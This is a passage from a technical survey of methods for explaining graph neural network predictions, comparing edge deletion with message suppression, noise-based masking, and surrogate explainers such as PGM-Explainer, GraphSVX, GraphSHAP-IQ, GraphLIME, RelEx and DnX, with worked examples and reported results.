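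Both results are valid. Deletion shows what the model would predict if the relation between a and b did not exist, while suppression shows what it would predict if the relation existed but b's message did not arrive. Deletion is the closer match for a chemist who wonders about a molecule without a certain bond. Someone studying how information flows through the network may prefer suppression, because it does not change the weights of the other messages.

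### When deletion and suppression agree

Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, worked out when the choice makes no difference. They write a message-passing layer as

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \phi\Big(h_v^{(l)},\ \mathrm{AGG}_{(u,v)\in E}\big[c_{uv}(E,H^{(l)})\,\psi(h_u^{(l)},h_v^{(l)})\big]\Big)$$

where ψ computes the message from u to v, c is the weight on that message, AGG pools the weighted messages and φ updates the node. The weight may depend on the set of edges E and on all the current representations H. Deletion and suppression give exactly the same output if every layer meets two conditions:

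- Adding a zero message never changes the pooled result.
- The weights on the remaining messages do not depend on which other edges exist.

The proof goes layer by layer. Neither operation changes the node features, so both start from the same values. If the representations agree before a layer, so do the messages. The remaining messages have the same weights under both operations, and the extra zeros under suppression have no effect, so the representations also agree after the layer. For graph classification, the proof also requires that the readout depend only on the final representations.

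In the graph isomorphism network (GIN), deleting an edge has the same effect as setting its message to zero, because each node adds up its neighbours' messages. With messages of 3, 6 and 9, either change to the last edge reduces the sum from 18 to 9. The two changes have different effects in a network that averages messages, because a zero message still counts in the denominator.

The graph convolutional network (GCN) does not meet the condition on weights, because it weights the message from u to v by 1/√(d<sub>u</sub>d<sub>v</sub>), where d is a node's number of neighbours plus one. If a GCN ran on the four-node graph, deleting c–d would reduce d<sub>c</sub> from 3 to 2 and so raise the weight on c's message to a from 0.33 to 0.41, even though the explainer had not changed the edge between c and a.

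GATv2, a version of the graph attention network, breaks the same condition because its attention weights always add up to 1 at each node. If three messages have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deleting the edge with weight 0.5 raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4, while suppression leaves them at 0.3 and 0.2.

If the layer pools by summing, a formula gives the difference between the two pooled results at node v in the first layer. With U for the set of removed edges and x for the input features, it is

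$$\Delta_v = \sum_{(u,v)\in E\setminus U}\big[c_{uv}(E\setminus U,X)-c_{uv}(E,X)\big]\,\psi(x_u,x_v)$$

The sum runs over the edges that remain, so the whole difference comes from messages that the explainer did not remove. The formula also covers averages, since an average is a sum in which each of n messages has weight 1/n. In the example with 3, 6 and 9, each of the two remaining messages has weight 1/2 after deletion and 1/3 after suppression, so the difference is (1/2 − 1/3)(3 + 6) = 1.5, which matches 4.5 − 3. The formula also explains why both operations gave 0.45 for c–d in the four-node graph. The only other message into c comes from a and is 0 in the first layer, so changing its weight has no effect.

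A large change in the weights does not always produce a large difference in the output. Di Mauro and colleagues note that if two messages are 1 and −1 and both their weights rise by 2, the changes cancel. After the first layer, the formula no longer applies if the representations already differ, because the messages then differ too.

To show that the failures are real, they compared the two operations on untrained networks, trying every possible set of removed edges in a small irregular graph. The largest difference in a class score was 0.605 for the GCN, 0.715 for GATv2 and zero for GIN. For GraphSAGE, tested with the same random weights for both pooling methods, it was zero with sum pooling and 0.410 with mean pooling.

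### Rankings built and scored both ways

An explainer has to at least partly remove edges to rank them, and an evaluator then removes the top-ranked edges to compute deletion fidelity. The two may use different removal operations. Di Mauro and colleagues built one ranking with deletion and one with suppression, and scored each ranking with both operations.

The rankings come from integrated gradients, which gives every edge a gate, opens all the gates together from 0 to 1, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each gate along the way. In the deletion version, the gate acts before the model computes degrees or attention weights, so a half-open gate also changes the weights on other messages. In the suppression version, the gate multiplies the message after the model has computed those weights. The method needs gradients, so a query-only explainer cannot use it.

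The study covered nine graph-classification datasets, four synthetic and five real, and three architectures (GIN, GCN and GATv2). For each pairing of dataset and architecture, Di Mauro and colleagues trained 40 models, using ten random seeds at each depth from two to five layers. They explained predictions on up to 50 test graphs per model. For each graph, they removed the top 10% to 50% of edges in steps of 10% and measured the area under the curve of output change. The output was the logit of the predicted class, the model's raw score before conversion to a probability.

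GIN served as a check on the code, because deletion and suppression should give the same scores with that model. The largest difference across its nine datasets was below 0.00001. On Tox21, a toxicity dataset, the models were barely better than guessing, so Di Mauro and colleagues left those results out. That left 11 model-dataset pairings, eight with GCN and three with GATv2. The table gives five of them, including the two exceptions to the main pattern.

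| Dataset and architecture | Advantage of the deletion-built ranking, scored by deletion | Advantage of the suppression-built ranking, scored by suppression |
|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 |
| MUTAG, GCN | 0.438 | 0.300 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 |

In nine of the 11 pairings, each ranking did better than the other when the evaluator used the operation that had produced it. Di Mauro and colleagues call this pattern matched superiority. The areas cover removal of up to half the edges, so an advantage of 0.438 means the logit changed by about 0.88 more on average over that range.

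Matched superiority requires both advantages to be positive. Di Mauro and colleagues also tested whether the gap between the two rankings depends on how the evaluator scores them. They measured this interaction as the sum of the two advantages, and it was reliably positive in 10 of the 11 pairings. On Synth-Dist, where the label depends on the distance between two planted motifs, the interaction was positive even though the suppression-built ranking did better under both kinds of scoring.

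BA-2Motifs with GCN was the only pairing without a reliable interaction, and its result varied with depth, from +0.43 at two layers to −0.92 at four. This may be because the main analysis treats the two directions of an edge separately, so it can remove the message from u to v and leave the one from v to u. When Di Mauro and colleagues removed both directions together, the interaction became positive for BA-2Motifs, and all 11 pairings showed matched superiority. Removing both together is probably more useful for undirected data such as molecules, because a chemical bond can't be removed in only one direction.

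The choice of output also matters. Using the probability instead of the logit left the number of pairings with an interaction at ten, but BA-2Motifs gained one and SPMotif, another synthetic dataset, lost one. A paper that reports deletion fidelity without saying how it removed edges, in what unit, and which output it measured omits details that can change which ranking scores best.

A ranking does best on the measure that matches its construction, which is not very surprising. More importantly, the choice of operation can decide the winner of a comparison. How widely this holds is less clear, because the main experiment used one ranking method and only graph classification, and all three GATv2 pairings involved molecules.

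GNNExplainer, which learns a soft mask by gradient descent, gave weaker results. PyTorch Geometric's version uses suppression, because it multiplies messages by the mask after normalisation. Di Mauro and colleagues compared it with a deletion version, which applies the mask before the model computes degrees or attention. In only four of the 11 pairings did each mask score higher than the other under the removal method used to build it. In five of the GCN pairings, the mask built with deletion scored higher even under suppression.

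These GNNExplainer results are hard to interpret because restarting the explainer on the same graph often gave a very different ranking. In a pilot, the rankings had not settled even after 1,600 optimisation steps, and the main runs used only 100. Some of the difference between the GNNExplainer and integrated gradients results may therefore be noise.

Di Mauro and colleagues made a simpler comparison that avoids part of this problem. They took each ranking from PyTorch Geometric's version and scored that same ranking with both suppression and deletion. The two scores differed reliably in seven of the 11 pairings. Suppression gave the higher score in five and deletion in two, so no fixed correction could convert one score into the other. Two papers could report different fidelity for the same explainer on the same model only because their code removes edges differently.

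### Soft masks and shrinking messages

A soft mask multiplies each message by a number between 0 and 1, so it makes messages smaller as well as removing information. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, argue that explainers can mistake the effect of smaller messages for the loss of the information they carried. They measure the size of the messages in a layer by the mean of their squared lengths, which they call the message scale. If edge e has mask value ρ<sub>e</sub> and carries a share η<sub>e</sub> of the layer's message scale, then

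$$\frac{S_{\text{masked}}}{S_{\text{original}}} \le 1-\sum_e (1-\rho_e^2)\,\eta_e$$

Suppose one edge carries 10% of the message scale and has a mask value of 0.5. Halving a message's length quarters its squared length, so the edge loses three quarters of its 10%, and the layer keeps at most 92.5% of its scale. If this happened in each of five layers, multiplying the ratios would give about 68%. Luo and colleagues call the growing mismatch Scale Drift.

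The proof considers only the mask applied in each layer and holds that layer's input fixed, but in a real network earlier masks also change the input. That should usually shrink the messages further, but it can enlarge them. For example, a node that adds messages of 5 and −4 gets 1, but if the mask halves the second message, the node gets 3 and the next layer receives a larger input. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the drift grows with depth. Luo and colleagues measured message scale in GCN and GIN models and found that the gap between masked and original messages persisted or widened through the layers.

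They also tested whether poor explanations could be the cause. They used molecule datasets with annotated substructures, such as the ring that determines a label, and gave the annotated edges a mask value of 1 and all others 0. Even with these ground-truth masks, the model's representation of the graph was far from the original, so poor explanations cannot be the only cause. Some shift was inevitable, however, because the annotated edges in their Mutagenicity data are on average only 3.8% of the total, and the mask therefore blocks nearly all the messages.

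It is debatable whether the shrinkage is a distortion. Luo and colleagues accept that removing an edge reduces the message scale, and object only to treating the whole response as a measure of the edge's information. But in a GIN, the size of a sum can carry information. A model that counts rings might rely on it, and deleting an edge from the graph would shrink the sum in the same way. For such a model, keeping the scale constant would hide part of how it works.

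### Replacing messages with noise

Luo and colleagues propose to replace messages with noise of the same length. For each message m, they draw a vector ε of equal length in a random direction and send

$$\sqrt{\rho}\,m+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon$$

The message passed on is the original at ρ = 1, pure noise at ρ = 0, and a mix of the two in between. The mix has the same expected squared length as the original, because the two parts contribute shares of ρ and 1 − ρ and the cross term averages to zero. For a message of (3, 4), which has length 5, an ordinary mask of 0.25 reduces the length to 1.25. With ρ = 0.25, the noise version sends half the original message plus 0.87 times a random vector of length 5, so the squared length is still 25 on average.

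This keeps each message's expected squared length the same but not the length of the pooled result. If ten neighbours send identical messages of length 1, their sum has length 10. Ten independent random vectors of length 1 typically have a sum of length about 3.2, because they partly cancel. The next layer can therefore still receive a smaller input. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, however, noise kept the message scale closer to the original than masking did.

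The effect on predictions was mixed. Luo and colleagues applied the same ground-truth masks with ordinary masking and with noise and measured how much the log-probability of the original class fell.

| Dataset | Fall with masking | Fall with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Rings-Count | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Rings-Max | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Benzene | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 0.39 | 0.44 |
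| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The paper reports that noise reduced the shift in the graph representation by 70.9% and the loss of prediction by 78.8%, but these figures average only the two ring datasets. The average reductions across all six datasets are about 32% and 24%. With random masks of the same size, noise made predictions worse on all four other datasets. The ring datasets may be easier because their annotations cover about half of the edges or more, so noise replaces far fewer messages.

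NICE, the full explainer, learns how much of each message to restore, keeping the original prediction while restoring as little as possible. It then scores each edge by how much restoring it helps along a path from pure noise to that solution. On eight molecule datasets, its average recall of annotated edges was 76.7%, compared with 68.1% for the best earlier method. Its average AUC, which measures how well the ranking separates annotated edges from the rest, was 0.840 compared with 0.764.

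These are sizeable gains in agreement with the annotations. It is unclear how much the noise contributes, since NICE also differs from the methods it beat in its training objective and how it scores edges. Running NICE with ordinary masks instead of noise would isolate the effect of the noise, but the paper does not include that comparison.

### What remains with query-only access

Suppression and noise both require control of the messages inside the model. NICE also needs the model's embeddings and gradients. GNNExplainer and similar mask-learning methods need gradients as well, although Luo and colleagues list them as "black-box" explainers. An explainer that can only submit graphs and read outputs is limited to deleting or adding nodes and edges and changing node features.

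Some models also accept a weight for each edge. Setting a weight to zero can act as structural deletion if the model uses the weights when it computes degrees or attention, but it suppresses the message if the model applies the weights to finished messages. A user can test whether a zero weight is equivalent to deletion by submitting the graph once with the weight at zero and once without the edge. If the outputs differ, the two are not equivalent in that model. Equal outputs are less informative, since deletion and suppression can give the same output on a particular graph, as they did for c–d.

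Changing a node's features can sometimes have the same effect as suppressing an edge. In the four-node graph, setting b's feature to zero gives a probability of 0.45, the same as suppressing a–b. This works because b's only neighbour is a, whose own value starts at 0. In general, the change affects what the node sends along all its edges, and the node can receive new values from its neighbours in the first layer and pass them on in the second.

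An explainer could get closer to suppression by deleting the edge and attaching a new node with a feature of zero in its place. In the example with messages of 3, 6 and 9, the average would then be 3, as with suppression. This is still an approximation in deeper networks, because the new node also receives messages. An attention network might give the new node a different weight from the neighbour it replaced, and in graph classification the new node would enter the readout.

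These workarounds are unnecessary with a GIN, since structural deletion gives the same output as suppression. But a user with query-only access can rely on this only if they know that the model is a GIN, and the provider may not disclose its architecture.

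## Fitting a simple model to the responses

Querying the model gives the explainer a table with one row per perturbed graph, listing the change and the model's response. The explainer usually fits a simpler surrogate model to this table to produce an explanation. A linear surrogate gives each node or edge a score. PGM-Explainer fits a Bayesian network, which describes how the effects of nodes depend on each other. The type of surrogate also determines which effects the explainer can miss.

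### The response table

For graph classification, Vu and Thai record one bit per node for whether they perturbed its features, and one bit for whether the graph's prediction changed significantly. For node classification, they record two bits per node, one for its features and one for its prediction. The target is one of these nodes, so they can use a single table of these bits to explain many predictions. Recording only bits discards the size of each change.

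Suppose a graph classifier relies on only two nodes, u and w. A "backup" model keeps its prediction as long as at least one of them is intact. A "matching" model's prediction depends on whether u and w have the same colour, and perturbing a node switches its colour. If the explainer perturbs each node with probability one half, all four combinations are equally common. The table shows whether the prediction changes (1) or not (0), and the values from the best additive fit.

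| u perturbed | w perturbed | Backup model | Additive fit | Matching model | Additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| yes | no | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 |
| no | yes | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |

For the backup model, the additive fit gives both nodes a coefficient of 0.5. It identifies the right nodes but, as with the two fraud models, doesn't show how they work together. For the matching model, both coefficients are zero, so the surrogate implies that neither node matters.

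### Narrowing down the candidates

A Bayesian network connects variables with arrows that never form a loop. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. For the backup model, arrows would run from u and w to the prediction. The prediction's table would show that it changes only if both nodes are perturbed, which is information the additive fit loses.

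Searching all possible networks is infeasible for more than a few variables, so PGM-Explainer first discards most nodes. This step is meant to keep the target's Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables whose values make all the others useless for predicting the target. In a Bayesian network, this set consists of the target's parents, its children and its children's other parents.

Finding the blanket exactly takes tests that hold other variables fixed. Holding ten binary variables fixed splits the data into 1,024 groups, which is more groups than most of the experiments had samples. Vu and Thai use only pairwise tests and settle for a larger set that contains the blanket. If S(v) is the set of variables that depend on v, including v itself, the candidate set for target t is

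$$U(t) = \bigcup_{v \in S(t)} S(v)$$

The explainer keeps every variable that depends on the target, and every variable that depends on one of those. The paper's first theorem is that U(t) contains the Markov blanket if the distribution has a perfect map, which is a Bayesian network whose structure implies exactly the independences that hold in the distribution. In a perfect map, an arrow between two variables means that they depend on each other, so the target's parents and children are in S(t). A child's other parent may be independent of the target, but it depends on the child, so the second step includes it.

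Another version requires the target to have no children in the network. The blanket then consists only of parents, and S(t) is enough. With 20 nodes, this takes about 20 tests instead of 190. The explanation is also easier to read because every relevant node has an arrow pointing to the prediction.

The algorithm then ranks the candidates by how strongly they depend on the target and keeps only the top M, a step that the theorem does not cover. A child's other parent can be independent of the target when considered alone, so it would rank near the bottom. Unless M is large enough to keep every candidate, the explainer may discard variables that the larger set was meant to retain.

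### Choosing the network

PGM-Explainer scores each possible network on the remaining variables with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\mathrm{BIC}(B) = \ell(B) - \frac{\log n}{2}\,\mathrm{Dim}(B)$$

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood, which measures how well the network B fits the n samples, and Dim is the number of free probabilities in B's tables. The penalty discourages arrows that improve the fit only slightly. Vu and Thai search for a high-scoring network by hill climbing, which changes one arrow at a time and keeps a change if it raises the score.

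With 800 samples from the backup model, adding an arrow from u to the prediction raises the log-likelihood by about 173 and the penalty by 3.3. Then adding an arrow from w raises the log-likelihood by another 277 and the penalty by another 6.7. Hill climbing therefore adds both arrows, and the probability table correctly describes the joint effect of u and w.

In one of Vu and Thai's examples, a node E belongs to a five-node motif and the model assigns it the role "purple". The fitted network gives "purple" a probability of 47.2% when nothing is known about E's neighbours, and 65.8% when the state of one neighbour, A, is known. The output is a set of nodes and a description of how they jointly affect the prediction. It includes no edges of the input graph, because the arrows in the fitted network only describe statistical dependence between columns of the response table.

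Vu and Thai also prove that their procedure finds a network with exactly the independences in the sampled distribution, provided that samples are unlimited, the distribution has a perfect map, and the target has no children. The guarantee covers only the responses to one kind of perturbation. A different perturbation rate or replacement value would produce a different distribution, and possibly a different correct network.

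### When there is no perfect map

Vu and Thai acknowledge that some distributions have no perfect map, and the matching model produces one of them. When the explainer perturbs each node with probability one half, the prediction changes half the time whether or not u is perturbed, and the same is true of w. Every pair of variables is independent, so a perfect map would have no arrows. But u and w together determine the response, and a network without arrows cannot represent that dependence.

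PGM-Explainer would normally discard both nodes at the pairwise tests. Even if it kept them, hill climbing from an empty network would add neither arrow, because the search adds one arrow at a time. Adding both arrows raises the log-likelihood by about 555 and incurs a penalty of 10, but adding either one alone does not raise it and incurs a penalty of 3.3. PGM-Explainer can therefore describe joint effects that the additive fit misses, but only if each node also has a detectable effect on its own.

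Whether a pairwise test detects this kind of effect can depend on the perturbation rate. At a rate of 0.1, the matching model's prediction changes in 90% of samples with u perturbed and 10% of the others, so a pairwise test would easily find u. The pairwise association disappears only at a rate of exactly one half, the default in the two later implementations of PGM-Explainer.

Node classification can break the assumption in another way. Suppose the predictions for the target t and another node v both change exactly when u is perturbed. Given either u or v, the other provides no further information about t. A perfect map therefore cannot have an arrow between t and either of them, although t depends on both. The fitted network has to link t to one of them, and it may be v, whose features have no effect on the target. Such overlaps are likely to be common, because all the predictions come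 from one deterministic model and nearby nodes share most of their inputs.

Statisticians have developed weaker assumptions for the corresponding problem. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) extends a standard Markov blanket algorithm to detect variables that matter only in pairs. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) addresses larger groups and suggests that such relationships may well be rare in nature. The number of tests rises quickly with group size.

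### The 2020 results

Vu and Thai compared PGM-Explainer with GNNExplainer and SHAP, a widely used additive method that they adapted to graphs. On six synthetic datasets with planted motifs, each explainer returned as many nodes as the target's motif contained, and accuracy was the share of those nodes that belonged to the motif.

| Synthetic dataset | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
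| SHAP | 0.947 | 0.741 | 0.872 | 0.884 | 0.641 | 0.741 |
| GNNExplainer, as first published | 0.925 | 0.836 | – | 0.948 | 0.875 | – |
| GNNExplainer, as rerun | 0.729 | 0.750 | 0.741 | 0.862 | 0.842 | 0.612 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.965 | 0.926 | 0.885 | 0.954 | 0.878 | 0.953 |

The largest gap is on the sixth dataset, which Vu and Thai designed so that a node's role cannot be determined from any single neighbour. This result fits their argument that additive methods miss joint effects. The evidence from the other datasets is weaker. Vu and Thai could not reproduce GNNExplainer's published scores with its default code, and PGM-Explainer beats those published scores by less than 0.01 on the fourth and fifth datasets.

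The PGM-Explainer paper also used Bitcoin-Alpha, a network of traders who rate each other from −10 to +10. The model predicted whether an account was trustworthy. An account in the explanation counted as wrong if it had not rated the target account or had rated it negatively. Precision for the top three accounts was 0.873 for PGM-Explainer, 0.537 for SHAP and 0.375 for GNNExplainer.

Later tests cast doubt on this result. *Distill n' Explain* (Pereira, Nascimento and colleagues, 2023) points out that Vu and Thai's evaluation considered only the target's direct neighbours as candidates, although the model had three layers. Accounts further away could not have rated the target, so this restriction ruled out many wrong answers in advance. When Pereira and colleagues applied the same restriction to every explainer, GNNExplainer scored 0.863, almost the same as PGM-Explainer. With candidates up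 to three hops away, PGM-Explainer fell to 0.670 and GNNExplainer to 0.801. The restriction alone cannot explain GNNExplainer's original 0.375, so other details of the set-up must also have differed.

Vu and Thai's final test used graphs made from images of handwritten digits. Ten people rated explanations of 48 correct predictions on a scale of 0 to 10, by how important they thought the highlighted nodes were to the model. They gave PGM-Explainer much higher ratings than SHAP or a simple gradient method. However, the raters could not see how the model worked, so their scores measure how plausible the explanations looked.

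### Shapley values from a weighted regression

GraphSVX, by Duval and Malliaros, returns one score for each node and each of the target's features. It aims for the Shapley value, which divides the model's output among M players. If v(S) is the output when only the players in S are present, player j receives

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

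The Shapley value is the only scoring rule that satisfies four conditions. The scores add up to the difference between the output with all players and the output with none, players with identical effects get equal scores, a player with no effect gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the separate scores.

In the four-node graph, the target a has three possible players, b, c and d. An absent node loses its edges, which gives these probabilities:

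| Nodes present besides a | none | b | c | d | b, c | b, d | c, d | b, c, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Node c adds 0.60 on its own, 0.15 when it joins b, 0.90 when it joins d, and 0.30 when it joins both. The formula weights these by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so c's Shapley value is 0.475. The values for b and d are 0.025 and 0.100, and the three add up to 0.60.

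GraphSVX estimates these values by fitting a linear surrogate, with a weight for each coalition of size s:

$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{M\,s}\binom{M-1}{s}^{-1}$$

The empty and full coalitions get infinite weight, so the surrogate must match them exactly, which makes its constant 0 and its coefficients add up to 0.60. With three players, the other six coalitions all have weight 1/3. Two coalitions give an estimate of each player's coefficient, the one where the player is alone and the one where only that player is missing. For b, the estimates are 0.30 and 0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30, which average 0. The averages for c and d are 0.45 and 0.075. The three averages add up to 0.525, so the regression divides the missing 0.075 equally among them. The resulting coefficients are 0.025, 0.475 and 0.100, the exact Shapley values.

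These values are correct, but the surrogate still approximates the model poorly. For the coalition of c and d, it predicts 0.575, but the model outputs 0.90. The proof that GraphSVX recovers Shapley values shows that it finds the best weighted linear fit, which can be far from the model's behaviour. In the matching model, both nodes have a Shapley value of zero.

The definition of an absent node also matters. When d is present without c, GraphSVX's repair step puts c back with neutral features to reconnect d to the target. Duval and Malliaros describe these as average features in the text of their paper, but their pseudocode copies the target's features.

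| Shapley values | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.100 |
| Repair with average features | −0.069 | 0.250 | 0.419 |
| Repair with the target's features | −0.025 | 0.425 | 0.200 |

All three rows are exact, and each adds up to 0.60. They differ in whether b supports the prediction and whether c or d matters most, because each is based on a different question about what the model would do without c.

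To score features, Duval and Malliaros also assume that the model is linear and the features are independent. Replacing a missing feature with its average gives the model's expected output only under these assumptions. If they fail, the scores are still Shapley values for the effect of that replacement, but not for the effect of leaving the feature unknown.

Duval and Malliaros also tested whether GraphSVX ignores irrelevant inputs. They added random nodes and features to two citation networks, retrained the models, and found almost none of the additions in GraphSVX's explanations. The test is valid only if the retrained models ignore the additions too. As evidence that they do, Duval and Malliaros report average attention weights of 0.11 for the added nodes and 0.15 for the real ones. That difference is small, so an explainer that leaves out all the added nodes may be omitting some that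 the model used.

### Exact interactions from receptive fields

A Shapley value combines a player's separate effect with its share of every joint effect. Möbius interactions keep them apart. The interaction of a set S is the part of the output that appears only when all of S is present:

$$m(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

In the four-node graph, b contributes 0.30 alone and c contributes 0.60. Their interaction is −0.45 because they share the average that reaches a. The interaction between c and d is 0.30, the interaction among b, c and d is −0.15, and all other terms are zero. A node's Shapley value is its contribution alone plus an equal share of each interaction it is part of. In the matching model, each node contributes −1 alone and the pair's interaction is +2, so the equal split gives both nodes zero and hides the effect.

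With n nodes there are 2<sup>n</sup> interactions, and in general an explainer has to query every subset to find them. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, show that most of these queries are unnecessary for some graph classifiers. Their method, GraphSHAP-IQ, keeps all the edges and replaces the features of absent nodes with an average. It relies on two facts:

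- In a network with L layers, a node's final representation depends only on features within L hops, its receptive field.
- If the readout is linear, for example a sum or average followed by one linear layer, the graph's output is a sum of separate contributions from the nodes.

If a set S includes a node x outside node i's receptive field, i contributes nothing to m(S). The terms in the formula for m(S) come in pairs that differ only in whether x is present, and i contributes the same amount to both terms in a pair, but with opposite signs, so its contributions cancel. An interaction can therefore be nonzero only if all its members fit inside one receptive field. The formula for such an interaction uses only subsets of that field, so the explainer never needs to query anything else.

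For a chain of 20 nodes and a one-layer network, each receptive field has at most three consecutive nodes. They contain 76 different subsets: the empty set, 20 single nodes, 37 pairs and 18 triples. Querying those 76 is enough to find every interaction exactly, compared with 1,048,576 subsets in total. In general, the number of queries is at most

$$\sum_{i} 2^{|N_i|}$$

where N<sub>i</sub> is the receptive field of node i. The count grows roughly in proportion to the size of the graph, but exponentially with the size of the receptive fields. More layers or denser connections quickly reduce the savings. On the Mutagenicity dataset, Muschalik and colleagues report that GraphSHAP-IQ needed about 100,000 times fewer queries with one layer, but only about 100 times fewer with three.

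For one molecule with 30 atoms, GraphSHAP-IQ made 7,693 queries instead of about a billion. It attributed the prediction of mutagenicity mostly to interactions within the NO₂ groups, and less to the nitrogen atoms alone. In a molecule containing benzene, the largest positive interaction was among all six carbon atoms of the ring. Single-node scores could not have shown that the model responds to the complete ring.

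GraphSHAP-IQ uses only the model's outputs, but the user has to know how many layers the model has and that its readout is linear. The method also uses logits rather than probabilities, because converting logits to probabilities is not linear. A user who sees only probabilities could use the log of the ratio of two classes' probabilities, which equals the difference between their logits.

Muschalik and colleagues also trained a model with a two-layer nonlinear readout, and it had interactions between nodes that shared no receptive field. A user who wrongly assumed a linear readout would miss these interactions. The user can test the assumption on one pair of distant nodes with four queries. A nonzero interaction would show that the assumption is false, but other pairs might interact even if this one does not.

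Heidari and Rabusseau train a surrogate on the model's responses to a sample of queries, then compute Shapley values and interactions from the surrogate without querying the model again. This method doesn't require knowledge of the model's architecture. The results are exact if the surrogate matches the model on every coalition. Otherwise, their bound on the error in the scores depends on the surrogate's error, which a user can estimate only from the coalitions they have queried.

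### Nonlinear surrogates

GraphLIME, by Huang and colleagues, scores the features of nodes near the target and can detect nonlinear effects. For each feature k, it builds a table K<sub>k</sub> of how similar each pair of nodes is on that feature. A table L does the same for the model's predictions. After centring and rescaling the tables, GraphLIME looks for weights β that reproduce L from the feature tables:

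$$\min_{\beta\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\Big\|L-\sum_k \beta_k K_k\Big\|^2+\rho\sum_k\beta_k$$

The penalty ρ sets most weights to zero. Suppose a word appears zero, one or two times in equal numbers of papers, and the model predicts "biology" only when it appears zero or two times. The correlation between the count and the prediction is zero, so a linear surrogate would ignore the word. GraphLIME can find the word because papers with the same count get the same prediction.

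GraphLIME is nonlinear in each feature, but it still adds the features' tables together. Suppose equal numbers of papers contain both of two words, only the first, only the second, or neither, and the model predicts "biology" only for papers with both or neither. As in the matching model, each word alone is then independent of the prediction, so GraphLIME would give both words a weight of zero. Because GraphLIME's samples are existing nodes, a high weight does not show that changing the feature would change the prediction. *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC* (2023) extends the approach from features to nodes.

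In RelEx, Zhang and colleagues use a more flexible surrogate, a graph convolutional network trained on the perturbed graphs and the original model's responses. This surrogate can represent joint effects but is too complex to interpret directly, so RelEx learns an edge mask on it, looking for a small set of edges that preserves the original prediction. Learning the mask requires gradients, but these come from the surrogate, so RelEx only needs to query the original model. One version of the mask gives soft scores, and the other selects a subgraph.

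The mask can be misleading if the surrogate is wrong. The surrogate is trained on graphs in which every edge is either present or absent, but the soft version of the mask evaluates it on fractional edges, where it is not guaranteed to behave like the original model. The search for a mask may also favour subgraphs for which the surrogate's prediction is too confident. A user can check the subgraph that RelEx returns with one more query to the original model.

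Zhang and colleagues measured how well each explainer ranked the edges of planted motifs above other edges, using a score for which 0.5 is no better than chance. Neither RelEx nor GNNExplainer did well on a dataset of trees with grids attached, where the subgraph version of RelEx scored 0.587 and GNNExplainer 0.567. They also tested a model built from weighted logical rules, to which GNNExplainer does not apply. The soft version of RelEx scored 0.708 on that model, and an adapted query-only method scored 0.522.

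RelEx can also produce several explanations for one prediction by rewarding masks that differ from earlier ones. In a molecule where the target atom belonged to two rings, one mask highlighted a single ring and another highlighted both. Zhang and colleagues preferred the mask with both rings because it made more chemical sense, but that does not show which mask better matches the model.

### Distilling the whole model

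The surrogates so far describe one prediction or the area around one node. DnX, by Pereira and colleagues, fits a single surrogate to all the model's predictions on a graph and uses it to explain any node. Training a simple model to imitate a complex one in this way is called distillation. The surrogate is a graph network without nonlinear layers:

$$\hat Y=\mathrm{softmax}(\tilde A^L X\Theta)$$

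Here X holds the features, Θ holds the learned weights, and Ã is the adjacency matrix after adding a link from each node to itself and adjusting for the number of neighbours. Raising Ã to the power L spreads information over L hops. Distillation needs only the original model's probabilities on the unaltered graph. It took less than 35 seconds on each dataset tested.

Because the surrogate is linear before the softmax, its logits for a node are a sum of one contribution from each nearby node, plus a constant. DnX looks for non-negative node weights that add up to 1 and keep the weighted sum as close as possible to the original sum. This problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. However, if all nodes contribute in the same direction, DnX puts all the weight on the node with the largest contribution.

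FastDnX skips the optimisation and scores each node by the dot product of its contribution and the total over all nodes. Suppose one node contributes (3, 0) to the logits of two classes and another contributes (0, 1), so the total is (3, 1). FastDnX gives them scores of 9 and 1. The second node gets a positive score even though it only supports the class that the surrogate did not predict, so a positive FastDnX score does not always mean support for the prediction.

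Pereira and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the original model's output can change when the explanation is applied, averaged over the graph and slightly altered copies of it:

$$\text{average change} \le \gamma\,\big\|\Delta \tilde A^L_u\big\| + 2\alpha$$

The first term accounts for the change in the surrogate's output for node u, and α is the largest distance between the outputs of the surrogate and the original model. α is multiplied by 2 because the two models' outputs can differ by up to α on the full graph and by up to α again on the masked graph. With α = 0.1, the original model's output could change by up to 0.2 more than the surrogate's.

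The bound holds only if the surrogate is accurate on the masked and altered graphs as well as the full one, but distillation uses only the full graph. A small error on the full graph doesn't guarantee a small error on the masked graph, where the original model may behave very differently. Checking the error on the masked graph would take more queries to the original model.

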